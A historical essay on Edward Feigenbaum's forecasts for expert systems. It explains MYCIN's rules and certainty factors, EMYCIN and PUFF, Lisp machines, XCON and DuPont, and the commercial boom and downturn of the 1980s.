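# Edward Feigenbaum's forecasts for expert systems, from 1980 to his 1992 retrospective

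## Feigenbaum and the idea of an expert system

Edward Feigenbaum (born 1936) is an American computer scientist at Stanford University and one of the founders of the field of expert systems, programs that use knowledge taken from experts to solve problems that require human expertise. Between 1980 and the early 1990s he published forecasts about how widely such programs would spread and what they would achieve. During those years the field had its first commercial boom, followed by a downturn that began around 1987. He wrote one survey of the field before the boom and another after it, under nearly the same title, so a reader can compare his expectations with his later judgement.

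By 1980 Feigenbaum had worked in artificial intelligence for almost as long as the field had existed. He described his start in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). He went to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh in 1952 to study electrical engineering, and in his last undergraduate year he joined a class of six taught by Herbert Simon, a social scientist who was turning to computing. In January 1956 Simon told the class that he and his colleague Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. He meant the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Simon handed out the manual for an early IBM computer, and Feigenbaum read it through the night. He stayed at Carnegie for a doctorate under Simon. In 1980 he headed Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project, the group that produced most of the early expert systems, and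 he would soon hold posts in companies that sold the technology.

The group's first large program was DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started in the mid-1960s. It proposed molecular structures for unknown organic compounds from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that bombards a small sample with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by the builders of a later Stanford program, describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasize specialized knowledge over general problem-solving methods. DENDRAL needed a great deal of chemical knowledge to produce plausible answers, and the practical difficulty was how to write that knowledge down. Feigenbaum preferred to write each piece as a separate if-then rule, an approach that came out of conversations with Newell at Stanford in the 1960s. The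 group later recoded much of DENDRAL's knowledge that way. Feigenbaum also named the work knowledge engineering, which means drawing out experts' knowledge and writing it in a form a program can use. He adapted the phrase from "epistemological engineering", a term coined by the British AI researcher Donald Michie.

### How MYCIN reasons

MYCIN carried these ideas into medicine. It gave advice on which bacteria were causing a patient's infection and which drugs to prescribe. It grew out of a plan by Stanford physicians and computer scientists to monitor antibiotic prescriptions. They soon saw that a program able to catch a bad prescription would need some expertise in choosing drugs, and they decided to build a consulting program. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote it as his doctoral work with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton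 Axline. At each meeting he could show the two physicians what followed from the rules they had stated at the previous one, which kept them interested and exposed mistakes early.

The program has two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules of thumb about infections, and the inference engine applies them to a particular patient. MYCIN's builders wrote both in Lisp, the usual language of AI research at the time, because Lisp let them treat the rules as data that the program could inspect and edit. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, described a version with 200 rules, mostly on infections of the blood. By 1978 MYCIN had almost 500 rules, and most of the newer ones dealt with meningitis.

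In plain words, one of Shortliffe's sample rules is that if an organism takes up the Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. A microbiologist could read and dispute this rule without knowing anything about programming.

MYCIN uses its rules mainly in reverse, a procedure AI researchers call backward chaining. It starts with something it has to establish, finds every rule whose conclusion bears on it, and then tries to establish the conditions of those rules. To identify an organism, for example, MYCIN first asks the physician, because the laboratory may already have identified it. If the physician does not know, the program collects all the rules that conclude anything about identity, including the streptococcus rule. That rule requires the stain, the shape and the growth pattern.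 These are laboratory findings, so MYCIN asks for them directly and stores the answers to avoid repeating the questions. Other conditions call for judgement, such as whether an organism is causing disease or is a contaminant. For those, MYCIN tries its rules first and asks the physician only if the rules give no answer.

The whole consultation follows from one top-level rule. In effect, if an organism requires treatment, MYCIN lists the drugs that may work and picks the best. To test whether an organism requires treatment, MYCIN has to establish whether any organism is significant. One rule for significance depends on whether the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule infers where the sample came from, so the program asks the physician. When a condition fails, MYCIN drops the rule and skips the questions that the rest of it would have required. The physician can type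 "WHY" at any point to see the chain of rules behind a question.

### How certainty factors combine

DENDRAL's rules had been categorical, but the physicians on MYCIN kept using words like "suggests", so the team needed a way to add up evidence that pointed to a conclusion without proving it. They used certainty factors, which are numbers between −1 and +1. +1 means that a hypothesis is known to be true, −1 means that the evidence has ruled it out, and 0 means that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances. All but about 60 of the 500 rules have a certainty factor from the expert who supplied the rule, and every fact about the patient has one too.

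Take the streptococcus rule again. Suppose the laboratory is certain of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the round shape (0.8) and less sure of the chains (0.6). MYCIN gives the set of conditions the value of its weakest member, 0.6, and multiplies by the strength of the rule:

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Now let a second rule, working from other evidence, also favour streptococcus, with a value of 0.5. For two positive values X and Y the combined value is

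Z = X + Y(1 − X)

which here comes to 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.71. The second rule closes half of the gap that the first had left between 0.42 and certainty. If a third rule then counts against streptococcus, with a value of −0.3, the signs differ and the formula becomes

Z = (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

or (0.71 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), about 0.59. For two negative values MYCIN applies the first formula to their sizes and puts the minus sign back. The order in which the rules fire makes no difference, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Certainty Factor Combination* points out: bring in the −0.3 before the 0.42 and the answer is still 0.59.

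The formula for mixed signs corrected a flaw in MYCIN's original method, which totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives an example in which eight or nine rules in favour of a hypothesis bring its total to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 then reduces the result to 0.199, just under MYCIN's 0.2 cutoff for taking a hypothesis seriously. Bill van Melle introduced the revised formula in about 1977, and it leaves the hypothesis above 0.99 on the same evidence.

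Other faults remained. The formula for positive values can be written as 1 − Z = (1 − X)(1 − Y), so each supporting rule multiplies the remaining doubt by a fraction, and ten rules of strength 0.3 are enough to reach 0.97. That is reasonable if the ten rules are independent, but badly wrong if they repeat the same information. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gave the example of radio, television and newspaper reports of mass deaths at Chernobyl, which the model counts as three pieces of evidence even though they all trace back to one source.

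Heckerman also worked out what the formula assumes. Let λ be the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a positive certainty factor is interpreted as 1 − 1/λ, the combining formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, as long as the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With more than two competing hypotheses, independence when the hypothesis is false is nearly impossible to achieve.

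MYCIN's builders knew of several of these limits by 1976 but did not change the model, mainly because the program's advice was good. The task also tolerated some error, because MYCIN had to find the group of organisms worth treating. The team accepted that the model would have been harder to trust if the program had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

Another of Heckerman's objections has more bearing on how large such a program can grow. A rule of logic holds whatever else is true, so anyone can add one to a program without checking the others, but the strength of a rule of evidence can depend on what else is known. A ringing burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, but much weaker evidence once the radio has reported an earthquake that could have set it off. To handle such cases correctly with certainty factors, the rule writer needs a separate rule for every combination of observations,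 and there are soon too many combinations to manage. The hope that a knowledge base could grow one independent rule at a time was therefore less well founded than it seemed.

### EMYCIN and PUFF

Because MYCIN's medical rules were separate from its inference engine, the Stanford group could remove them. The result was EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN", which kept the rule interpreter, the explanation facility and the tools for entering knowledge. This kind of product was later called a shell, a reusable inference engine that users fill with the rules of a new field. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* gives the aim as cutting the time needed to create an expert system by reducing the knowledge engineer's effort. Van Melle (1979) reports in *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* that builders had used EMYCIN in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

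The best-known system built with EMYCIN was PUFF, which interprets breathing tests. Lung specialists at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco had wanted such a program for several years but had failed to find a straightforward algorithm. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) reported in *PUFF* that with EMYCIN the specialists had a small working system within a few months. The hospital could not run its daily service on a research computer at Stanford, so the team rewrote the rules in BASIC for the hospital's own machine. From 1979 that version handled over 4,000 cases, at about ten patients a day. A specialist checked each report before signing it.

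Feigenbaum reported that PUFF had about 250 rules and that about 80 per cent of its reports were signed unchanged. Aikins and colleagues put the acceptance rate at about 85 per cent, and counted 64 rules in the EMYCIN version and 400 in the BASIC one. The rule counts probably date from different stages of the program's growth, and the difference between the acceptance rates is too small to matter. In most corrections, the specialist added a sentence comparing the results with an earlier visit, which PUFF had no way to represent.

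PUFF succeeded on a task that suited it unusually well. The relevant knowledge was limited, nearly all the data came from one laboratory and were already in a computer, and the staff wanted the help. Physicians did not have to sit at a terminal and answer questions, as they did with MYCIN. Unlike MYCIN, PUFF was in routine use by the end of the field's first decade, one of two medical AI programs that were. Even in a program this small, Aikins and colleagues found that changing one rule sometimes altered the behaviour of others unexpectedly, as Heckerman's analysis would predict.

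### The knowledge principle

Feigenbaum concluded from these programs that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains and only secondarily from its reasoning methods. He first set out this claim, the knowledge principle, in a 1977 paper, "The Art of Artificial Intelligence". The principle went against much of the earlier work in AI, including that of his own teachers, which aimed at problem-solving methods that would work in any field.

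EMYCIN is the clearest evidence for Feigenbaum's view that an expert system's performance depends more on its knowledge than on its reasoning method. The same inference engine could advise on infections with one set of rules and on lung disease with another, but could do neither without rules. The chaining was simple enough that the hospital's version of PUFF, the lung disease program, replaced it with ordinary BASIC procedures. But the Stanford group chose problems on which simple chaining had a fair chance of working, so their success doesn't show that better reasoning methods would add little on harder problems, where facts interact or the relevant knowledge has no clear boundary.

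The principle also implies a forecast. If knowledge is the source of power and the inference engine can be reused, then the pace of progress depends on how fast people can get knowledge out of experts and into programs. A guess about that speed is therefore also a guess about the future of the field. Feigenbaum called slowness at this step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. MYCIN gives a rough idea of the speed in the 1970s. It grew from 200 rules to almost 500 between 1975 and 1978, about a hundred rules a year, in a research group that had committed physicians but also much other work. A forecast built on this reasoning can fail because capturing knowledge stays slow, or because the extra knowledge improves programs less than the principle implies.

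Feigenbaum made his forecasts in these texts, two of them books with the writer Pamela McCorduck:

- 1980: "Expert Systems: Looking Back and Looking Ahead"
- 1980: "Knowledge Engineering: The Applied Side of Artificial Intelligence"
- 1983: *The Fifth Generation*, with McCorduck
- 1988: *The Rise of the Expert Company*, with McCorduck and his Stanford colleague H. Penny Nii
- 1992: "A Personal View of Expert Systems: Looking Back and Looking Ahead"
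- 1993: "Tiger in a Cage", a conference talk

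## What Feigenbaum forecast in 1980

Feigenbaum's two papers of 1980 overlap heavily. *Expert Systems: Looking Back and Looking Ahead* (1980), a talk he gave at a German computing conference, has the same opening as *Knowledge Engineering* (1980), which he circulated as a Stanford memo that summer and later revised. He may also have written *Expert Systems in the 80s* (1980), a printout in Stanford's archive. The catalogue lists him only as its collector, but it does the same for a 1984 copy of *Knowledge Engineering*, which is certainly his. The printout may be a draft of "Expert Systems in the 1980s", an essay published under his name in 1981 in an Infotech report on machine intelligence. The forecasts discussed below come from *Knowledge Engineering*, and none depends on the Infotech essay.

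### The argument from cheap computers

Feigenbaum regarded the spread of knowledge-based programs as more or less inevitable. He expected the cost of computers to fall drastically over the next two decades, leading doctors, managers and other professionals to use them for help with increasingly complicated work. In his view, most of computer science could help them only with mathematical, statistical or routine problems, which were rare outside engineering and the physical sciences. The rest of their work, which he took to be most of the world's work, required symbolic reasoning with detailed professional knowledge. He concluded that their computers would have to be "intelligent assistants" with that knowledge built in.

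In 1980 Feigenbaum thought powerful, affordable computers for expert systems would arrive soon. He pointed to Intel, then fourth in sales of integrated circuits, which was planning an unusually powerful chip computer and spending about $100 million on software for it. The plans included language understanding and pattern recognition. He also expected "professional workstations" at about $30,000, cheap enough to put diagnostic programs into wide medical use.

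Feigenbaum was right about price, and if anything too cautious. By 2000 a personal computer costing under $2,000 was far faster than anything his laboratory had owned in 1980. His argument fails at the next step, because professionals bought computers in enormous numbers but used them mainly for word processing, spreadsheets, email and looking things up. He had not allowed for software that only stores, arranges and sends information and leaves the reasoning to the professional. Some everyday programs do contain expertise, such as tax software and the drug-interaction checks in prescribing systems, but they are much narrower than the assistants he had in mind.

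Feigenbaum's forecast ran over twenty years, to 2000, so the sceptics of the early 1980s did not really contradict it. Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983), consultants at the British firm Butler Cox, thought expert systems were still primitive and unlikely to revolutionise data processing within five years. Feigenbaum also kept the idea of the assistant. In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) said that the early dream of a super-intelligent computer had partly turned into programs that give people intelligent help.

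### The $5,000 instrument

In his most concrete economic example, Feigenbaum suggested that adding expert knowledge to a $5,000 laboratory instrument could make it equal to a $100,000 one. DENDRAL made the idea plausible because it used chemists' knowledge to get more out of a mass spectrum than the raw readings showed.

The comparison leaves out the price of the knowledge. Suppose that building the knowledge base costs K dollars, and that N instruments share it. Each instrument then costs 5,000 + K/N, and the knowledge pays for itself when

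5,000 + K/N < 100,000, or N > K/95,000

If K is $2 million, an invented figure that would pay for several specialists for several years, encoding the knowledge saves money from the 22nd instrument on. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 instruments, each one's share of K is $2,000 and its total cost is $7,000, so Feigenbaum's comparison is nearly right as it stands. A laboratory that wants a single instrument gains only if K is below $95,000, which would not have bought much skilled labour in 1980. Buchanan (1981) reported in *Research on Expert Systems* that few expert systems existed and that their builders had spent months or years codifying the knowledge. K was small for PUFF, but PUFF dealt with an unusually compact subject.

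Other costs raise the threshold. The instrument needs a computer, and a $30,000 workstation reduces the saving per instrument from $95,000 to $65,000, which raises the break-even point to 31 instruments. If keeping the rules up to date costs $100,000 a year for ten years, the total cost of the knowledge rises to $3 million and the break-even point to 47. A company with hundreds of customers could reach any of these break-even points. A hospital or factory building a system for itself would need it to save money every time somebody used it.

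The example also has a physical limit. Knowledge can help interpret a cheap instrument's measurements, but it cannot replace a measurement the instrument never made. Carbon monoxide and nitrogen both have a molecular mass of 28 to the nearest whole number. An expensive spectrometer can tell them apart because their exact masses differ by about 0.01, but no rule can recover that difference from readings rounded to whole numbers. A rule might still exclude one of the gases on other grounds, such as how the chemist prepared the sample, so the example works for only some measurements.

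### The rise and fall of Lisp machines

Feigenbaum also argued that AI had outgrown its computers and needed machines specialised for processing symbols. His own group shared its main computer, a DEC machine with two processors, with medical AI projects around the country. By April 1980 there were 17 full projects and eight pilots. Stanford had installed a second DEC machine in August 1979 to relieve the congestion. It cost $175,000, and its processor ran at about half the speed of one of the first machine's processors.

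The alternative was the Lisp machine, a computer built to run Lisp, usually for one person at a time. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed it in the 1970s, and Feigenbaum's German paper cites their manual. The items a Lisp program adds may be whole numbers, fractions or something that cannot be added, and their types are often not known until the program runs. An ordinary computer needs extra instructions to check them. A Lisp machine stored a small tag with every item to mark its type, and the hardware checked the tags while it did the addition. The machine also helped reclaim memory that the program had finished using, a constant task in Lisp.

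Other researchers had similar hopes. Douglas Lenat, who worked in Feigenbaum's group, expected Lisp machines or a DEC mainframe shrunk onto a chip to relieve the computing shortage soon (Lenat 1978, *AI in the 80s*, private notes on a planning meeting). He was less sure that the shortage mattered so much, and asked in how many AI projects a lack of computing held back the research itself, not merely the speed of the finished program.

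For several years the hardware forecast looked accurate. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both founded by people from the MIT laboratory, were selling machines by the early 1980s, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market. The big computer makers became interested too. Hayes-Roth, in *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, listed IBM, DEC, Data General, Apollo and Texas Instruments among the companies that announced AI products in 1984. Symbolics, the market leader, was selling roughly $100 million a year by the mid-1980s. All the makers together had sold about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988, according to a common estimate.

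By then the Lisp machine business was already failing. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics shrank year after year and filed for bankruptcy in 1993, and Xerox and Texas Instruments gave up their Lisp machines. Programmers could now run Lisp for much less money on general-purpose workstations from Sun and other makers, using good compilers from companies such as Lucid and Franz. Many customers preferred to have their expert systems rewritten in C for computers they already owned, much as PUFF had been rewritten in BASIC for the hospital in San Francisco.

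The calculation for the $5,000 instrument also applies to processors. Designing one is a large fixed cost, which the makers of Lisp machines had to recover from a few thousand sales. The makers of general-purpose chips could spread theirs over far more machines and afford a faster design every few years, until special hardware had lost its advantage. The cheap computers Feigenbaum forecast thus undercut the specialised ones he also forecast. Intel's new chip, almost certainly the iAPX 432, is an example. This ambitious design came out in 1981, ran slowly and sold badly, while the company's plainer 8086 family went into the IBM PC.

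Feigenbaum was right that AI researchers needed far more computing power, and in the early 1980s a Lisp machine was a sensible way to get it. But his forecast of the hardware that applied AI would run on held true for less than a decade.

### The shortage of knowledge engineers

Feigenbaum warned that universities were training very few knowledge engineers, a shortage that better machines did not relieve. His colleagues had worried about this for some time. Lenat wrote in 1978 that even $100 million would not help, because there were too few competent researchers to spend it on. He added that if his own predictions for the 1980s failed, this would be the reason. The meeting had opened with a reading of Newell and Simon's overoptimistic forecasts of AI in the 1960s. According to Lenat, Newell and Simon had come to think that their big mistake was expecting a thousand of the best scientists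 to enter the field every year. In *An Overview of Expert Systems*, a survey for NASA, Gevarter (1982) also found a shortage of knowledge engineers and expected it to last.

Feigenbaum's answer was that an industry had to form, and one did, with his help. *Edward Feigenbaum's CV* lists him as chairman of Teknowledge in 1981–82 and a board member of IntelliCorp from 1984 to 1992, and in *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection* he counts both among the companies he started. The Computer Museum told visitors in *Expert Systems* (1985) that industry was using several hundred expert systems by 1985–86. His forecast was partly a statement of intent, so its success is weaker evidence of foresight than an outsider's would be. He also came to have a financial stake in it, though he had argued for the importance of expert knowledge well before he had anything to sell.

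Shells were meant to make each knowledge engineer more productive. Feigenbaum complained that AI researchers kept reinventing methods that others already understood, and he saw reusable packages as the way for the field to accumulate methods. One such package was EMYCIN, and another was AGE, by Nii and Nelleke Aiello, for programs that apply several separate bodies of expertise to one problem. His group held a workshop in February 1980 to introduce AGE to other medical AI researchers.

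This forecast came true quickly. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) described ART, a commercial toolkit for building expert systems, and IntelliCorp was then selling a competitor called KEE. But although a shell saves programming time, it does not shorten the interviews with experts. If interviewing and testing take four-fifths of the work on a project, even a perfect shell can save at most the remaining fifth.

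### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In 1980 Feigenbaum described knowledge acquisition as the critical bottleneck of AI. A knowledge engineer had to go back to the expert repeatedly, and the process had to be repeated for every new field. He warned that if people had to keep building knowledge by hand, generally powerful agents might not arrive until "well into the 21st century".

The British researcher Donald Michie, whom Gevarter cites, thought that a chess master might use as many as 50,000 patterns. If a pattern takes about as much work as a rule, one team working at MYCIN's pace of about a hundred rules a year would need roughly 500 years to write down what a chess master knows, and fifty teams would need ten years. A generally capable agent would need a great many skills besides chess.

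Michie found that about 30 rules were enough for expert play in one narrow problem, the chess ending of king and knight against king and rook, even though it has roughly two million positions. Feigenbaum could therefore be confident about specialised programs and pessimistic about general ones without contradicting himself.

The slow pace may have been only part of the difficulty. At the 1978 meeting, one participant mentioned the trouble AI researchers had getting knowledge out of experts at all. Bill Woods, another participant, replied that people's reports of their own thinking may be rationalisation, or even invention, because much of the brain's work happens in parallel and does not fit into sentences. If Woods was right, more knowledge engineers would produce more rules, but not necessarily better ones.

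Gevarter was more hopeful than Feigenbaum and gave dates. He expected that by 1990 programs would quickly guide an expert through building a knowledge base, and that around 2000 the first systems would begin to build knowledge bases from text with little human help. Feigenbaum warned of what would happen if nobody found a better method, but did not predict when one would be found.

### Experts' rules in writing

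Feigenbaum suggested that writing down the rules of thumb used by skilled practitioners "will perhaps be the most important contribution" of knowledge-based systems. Practitioners rarely teach or discuss these rules, and often do not notice that they use them. Gevarter quoted the remark in May 1982, so it comes from the original paper and not from Feigenbaum's later revision. Michie had a similar hope, and listed learning from the knowledge base as one of three ways to use an expert system.

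William Clancey had already begun to test the idea in his 1979 Stanford dissertation. He wrote a program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and he found that a rule could be adequate for prescribing correctly but inadequate for teaching. For example, one rule stopped MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to young children. The expert had supplied this conclusion without the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. MYCIN didn't need the reason, but a student who learned only the rule would not know when an exception was worth making.

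A written rule may also be false. At the 1978 meeting Peter Hart, who worked on expert systems in California, said that he knew an expert at craps, the dice game. Hart said you could get a hundred rules from the man and duplicate his play exactly, and all you would have was superstition. Rules in medicine and chemistry are easier to check than rules for craps, because patients recover or don't and a compound has one structure or another. In fields where results are slow or ambiguous, a knowledge base could preserve an expert's good and bad habits without any way to tell them apart.

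The industry that Feigenbaum called for probably also made a public record less likely. A company that had paid for its best engineer's rules had little reason to show them to competitors. It usually stored them in the format of the shell it had bought, so they were of little use to anyone without that software.

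## The forecast of business adoption and the downturn

The industry that Feigenbaum called for in 1980 owed much of its early funding to Japan. In October 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers designed to reason with knowledge. The planners aimed for knowledge bases with tens of thousands of rules, far more than any program then had. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and McCorduck presented the project to American readers as a challenge. They forecast that knowledge packaged in programs would become a main source of national wealth, and that expert systems would be ordinary equipment in offices and factories during the 1990s.

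Alarm over Japan helped to fund the boom. According to the Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report for the corporate clients of a British consultancy, serious investment in expert systems began with the Japanese announcement, and Europe alone had since put in several billion dollars. At a meeting of people who had run the early companies, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Feigenbaum recalled that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had used the Japanese project to argue for a bigger budget. Brad Allen of Inference, which made the ART toolkit, said that the company was taking in a million dollars a month a month after it began shipping. He thought federal money had given the first companies a badly distorted picture of their market.

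Feigenbaum had a stake in that market. He had been chairman of Teknowledge, and he was still a director of IntelliCorp, which sold expert-system tools, when his 1988 book recommended expert systems to managers. The New York Review of Books described him in its review of *The Fifth Generation* as a co-founder of two AI software companies, so readers could have known about his interests. Software Memories' *AI memories*, whose author earned a large bonus for helping Teknowledge raise money, calls the company the most hyped of the vendors and singles out Feigenbaum among its academic supporters.

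### XCON and DuPont

*The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), by Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, drew on more evidence than the earlier book. It described how more than twenty companies, mostly American and Japanese, had used expert systems, and reported tenfold gains in productivity. The authors sorted systems by size into rabbits, buffaloes and elephants. No elephants existed yet, and they called for much larger knowledge bases.

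The most famous of the large systems was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its VAX computers. Customers ordered a VAX as a set of components, and orders differed so much that staff often missed a cable or a part. XCON checked the order for missing or incompatible items, assigned the components to boxes and cabinets, and planned the floor layout and cabling. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version, R1, and DEC began using it in 1980. The system reasoned in the opposite direction from MYCIN, starting from the order and applying whichever rule fitted the configuration so far. Each step added or placed a component, until nothing was left to place.

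By the late 1980s DEC put the net benefit of XCON and its related programs at more than $40 million a year. Feigenbaum said in 2018 that upkeep had cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, because the products kept changing. XCON had about 6,200 rules in 1987, and DEC's staff changed about half of them every year, at roughly $870 per changed rule. DEC could easily afford this, since the benefit was about fifteen times the upkeep. A manufacturer with as many products but a tenth of the orders would have had about the same upkeep but perhaps $4 million a year in benefits, and it would also have had to recover the cost of building the program.

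DuPont, the chemical company, built many small systems. Ed Mahler, who ran its AI programme, said in the book that a typical system took one person about a month to build and saved $100,000 a year, and that the seventy systems in routine use had returned seven times their cost on average. These figures are consistent if a system cost about $14,000, which is plausible for a month of skilled work and some software. But according to the book, DuPont had over 200 systems and a total return of about $10 million in four years. Two hundred systems saving $100,000 each would have returned twice that in a single year, so many of them must have been new, little used or worth much less than Mahler's typical case.

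Companies expected rapid growth in their use of expert systems. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives Mahler's forecast that DuPont would have 2,000 systems by 1990, up from 200. Herbert Schorr of IBM expected the number of systems at his company, then 50, to double every year for the next few years.

The book's cases prove that expert systems could pay off, sometimes very well, but not how often they did. Mahler's average covers only systems in routine use, so it leaves out any that DuPont's staff started and dropped. Suppose every attempt costs the same and each success returns seven times its cost. The programme then breaks even if one attempt in seven succeeds. If one in three succeeds, the company gets back 2.3 times what it spent, and if one in ten does, it loses 30 per cent of its money. A book about companies with successes to report would look much the same at all three success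 rates.

### More cautious forecasters

Chang and colleagues, the Butler Cox consultants who in 1983 expected no revolution in data processing within five years, had examined a wider range of projects. Of the 41 systems on their list, only R1 had made a real commercial difference. They thought a typical system might cost a million dollars or more, and that a large knowledge base would be as hard to maintain as to build. They said the field needed, among other things, better ways of acquiring knowledge, more trained people and cheaper hardware, and they considered only the hardware certain to arrive. Most of this held up well, but the cost estimate proved too high, at least for small systems, because cheap shells on personal computers soon let DuPont build one for about a seventieth of that sum.

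Some AI researchers were nervous too. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale asked the audience to imagine that within five years the big government programmes had disappointed, the start-ups had failed and the money had gone. He said some people called this an "AI winter". McDermott thought the scenario unlikely and said he was raising it so that the field could avoid it, though writers often cite the panel as a prediction of the downturn.

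The market research firm INPUT (1985) was more definite. It quoted Ada Lovelace's observation about Charles Babbage's analytical engine, from the 1840s, that people tend to overrate a new invention and then undervalue it. INPUT was certain that expert systems would go through the same cycle, as databases and programming languages had, but could not tell how far along they were.

In *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) of Xerox compared the inflated expectations with actual projects. They described one quick way to build a system, the "low road", which was to program it directly in Lisp on one of the new AI machines. They thought this suitable where the knowledge base was small and did not need to change often. XCON was far from meeting that condition, since half its rules changed every year.

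In October 1987 the Butler Cox Foundation changed its mind. It told members that its 1983 forecast had been correct, that expert systems were now ready for business, and that companies had limited time to gain an advantage from them. *New Scientist* had already reported, in December 1986, that the bubble was bursting. Of 104 of the foundation's own members who answered a questionnaire, only 13 per cent had a system in operation, and another 62 per cent had one in development or on trial. Suppliers claimed that customers were using their products in 4,400 applications, but two suppliers accounted for 3,500 of these.

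D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in a survey for the British government's Alvey research programme, found a similar gap between activity and use. A sizeable group of users each had two to five working applications, mostly built by tiny teams with modest goals, while some well-known names in the field had not yet put any system into business use. Both surveys suggest that many more companies were experimenting with expert systems in 1987 than were relying on them.

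### Systems built, systems kept and vendors lost

American companies kept building expert systems after the vendors' troubles began. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an annual review in a newsletter edited by the analyst Paul Harmon, estimated that several hundred medium-sized and large systems and several thousand smaller ones were working. If DuPont had reached Mahler's 2,000 by then, it would have owned a large share of the country's expert systems.

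John Durkin of the University of Akron catalogued about 2,500 systems from many fields in the early 1990s. Durkin (1996), in *Expert Systems: A View of the Field*, called reports of decline "greatly exaggerated" and found impressive growth. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* covers only business and reports 440 systems in use. Nearly all the papers behind that figure appeared in 1986 or later. Counts based on publications tend to measure how many systems people built, because builders write a paper when a system goes into service and rarely write another when they switch it off.

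Durkin is also the usual source for the claim that two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used expert systems in their daily business. *Utilization and Benefits of Expert Systems in Manufacturing* (Wong, Chong and Park, 1994) partly checks this claim with a survey of 98 industrial companies from the same list. It found that 52 per cent used expert systems in manufacturing, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a sample of that size. Some of the others may have used them elsewhere, such as in finance, so Durkin's figure is possible. But a company with one small program counts as a user in such a survey, just as DEC does.

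The best evidence on how long systems lasted comes from Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill took a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987 and found out by telephone what had happened to them over the next five years. About a third were still thriving in 1992, and most of the rest had fallen into disuse. If the losses came at a steady rate, roughly 20 per cent of the systems disappeared each year. At that rate, a company with 200 systems, as DuPont had, would have had to build 40 new ones a year to keep the same number. Gill also found that most of the short-lived systems failed because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, nobody had managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities had shifted, rather than for technical or economic reasons.

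The vendors did worse than their customers. Harmon's newsletter reported that several had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, while the companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident. It had forecast sales of 7,000 medium-priced tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but vendors sold about 4,500 and 237. By the newsletter's revised count they had sold about 3,500 and 175 in 1988, so sales grew by 29 and 35 per cent. That was good growth by the standards of most industries, but a company that had hired staff to meet the forecasts could still fail. The two kinds of tool together brought in about $52 million. Gill recalls that Wall Street had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, and that the actual market was smaller by an order of magnitude.

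In 1990 the newsletter considered Lucid, the leading seller of Lisp software, a clear survivor, but Lucid went bankrupt in 1994. IntelliCorp moved into object-oriented programming, a general way of organising software, and Inference moved into customer service software.

### Explanations of the downturn

At the 2018 meeting, the former executives and researchers disagreed about what had gone wrong. Feigenbaum first pointed to the difficulty of acquiring knowledge. In 1987 he had asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories, a strong supporter of AI, what he should tell people in the United States about expert systems. "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge," the president replied. Feigenbaum had described this bottleneck in 1980, and it helps to explain why companies built fewer systems than forecasters expected. But it cannot be the main reason so many of the systems Gill studied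 fell into disuse, because their builders had already captured the knowledge. The need for maintenance explains those cases better. Harmon pointed out that experts keep learning, so a knowledge base that nobody maintains is out of date within a year or two.

Feigenbaum also said that the companies had been selling "reasoning, not answers". According to his knowledge principle, the reasoning was the less valuable part of an expert system, and a shell contained little else. The principle was therefore a good argument against selling shells, the main business of both his companies. Reid Smith of Schlumberger, the oilfield services company, made a similar argument from the customer's side. He said that most of the work lay in getting the knowledge, and that the tools on sale may not have helped much with that. Douglas Lenat, who had advised Inference, remembered that customers first turned off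 ART's advanced features because they didn't understand them.

Selling answers could work. Denny Brown described a program that Teknowledge helped to build for the finance arm of General Motors, which lent money to car dealers. Two employees there could tell from a dealer's accounts that fraud or bad management was leading to bankruptcy, but they could not keep up with the volume. Shortly before the program was ready for testing, one dealer's bankruptcy cost the company $8 million. The team ran the program on that dealer's earlier accounts, and it detected the problem in those from about a year before the collapse. Brown added that this work required people with Stanford master's degrees in AI, so Teknowledge could not expand it nearly as fast as a company can copy software.

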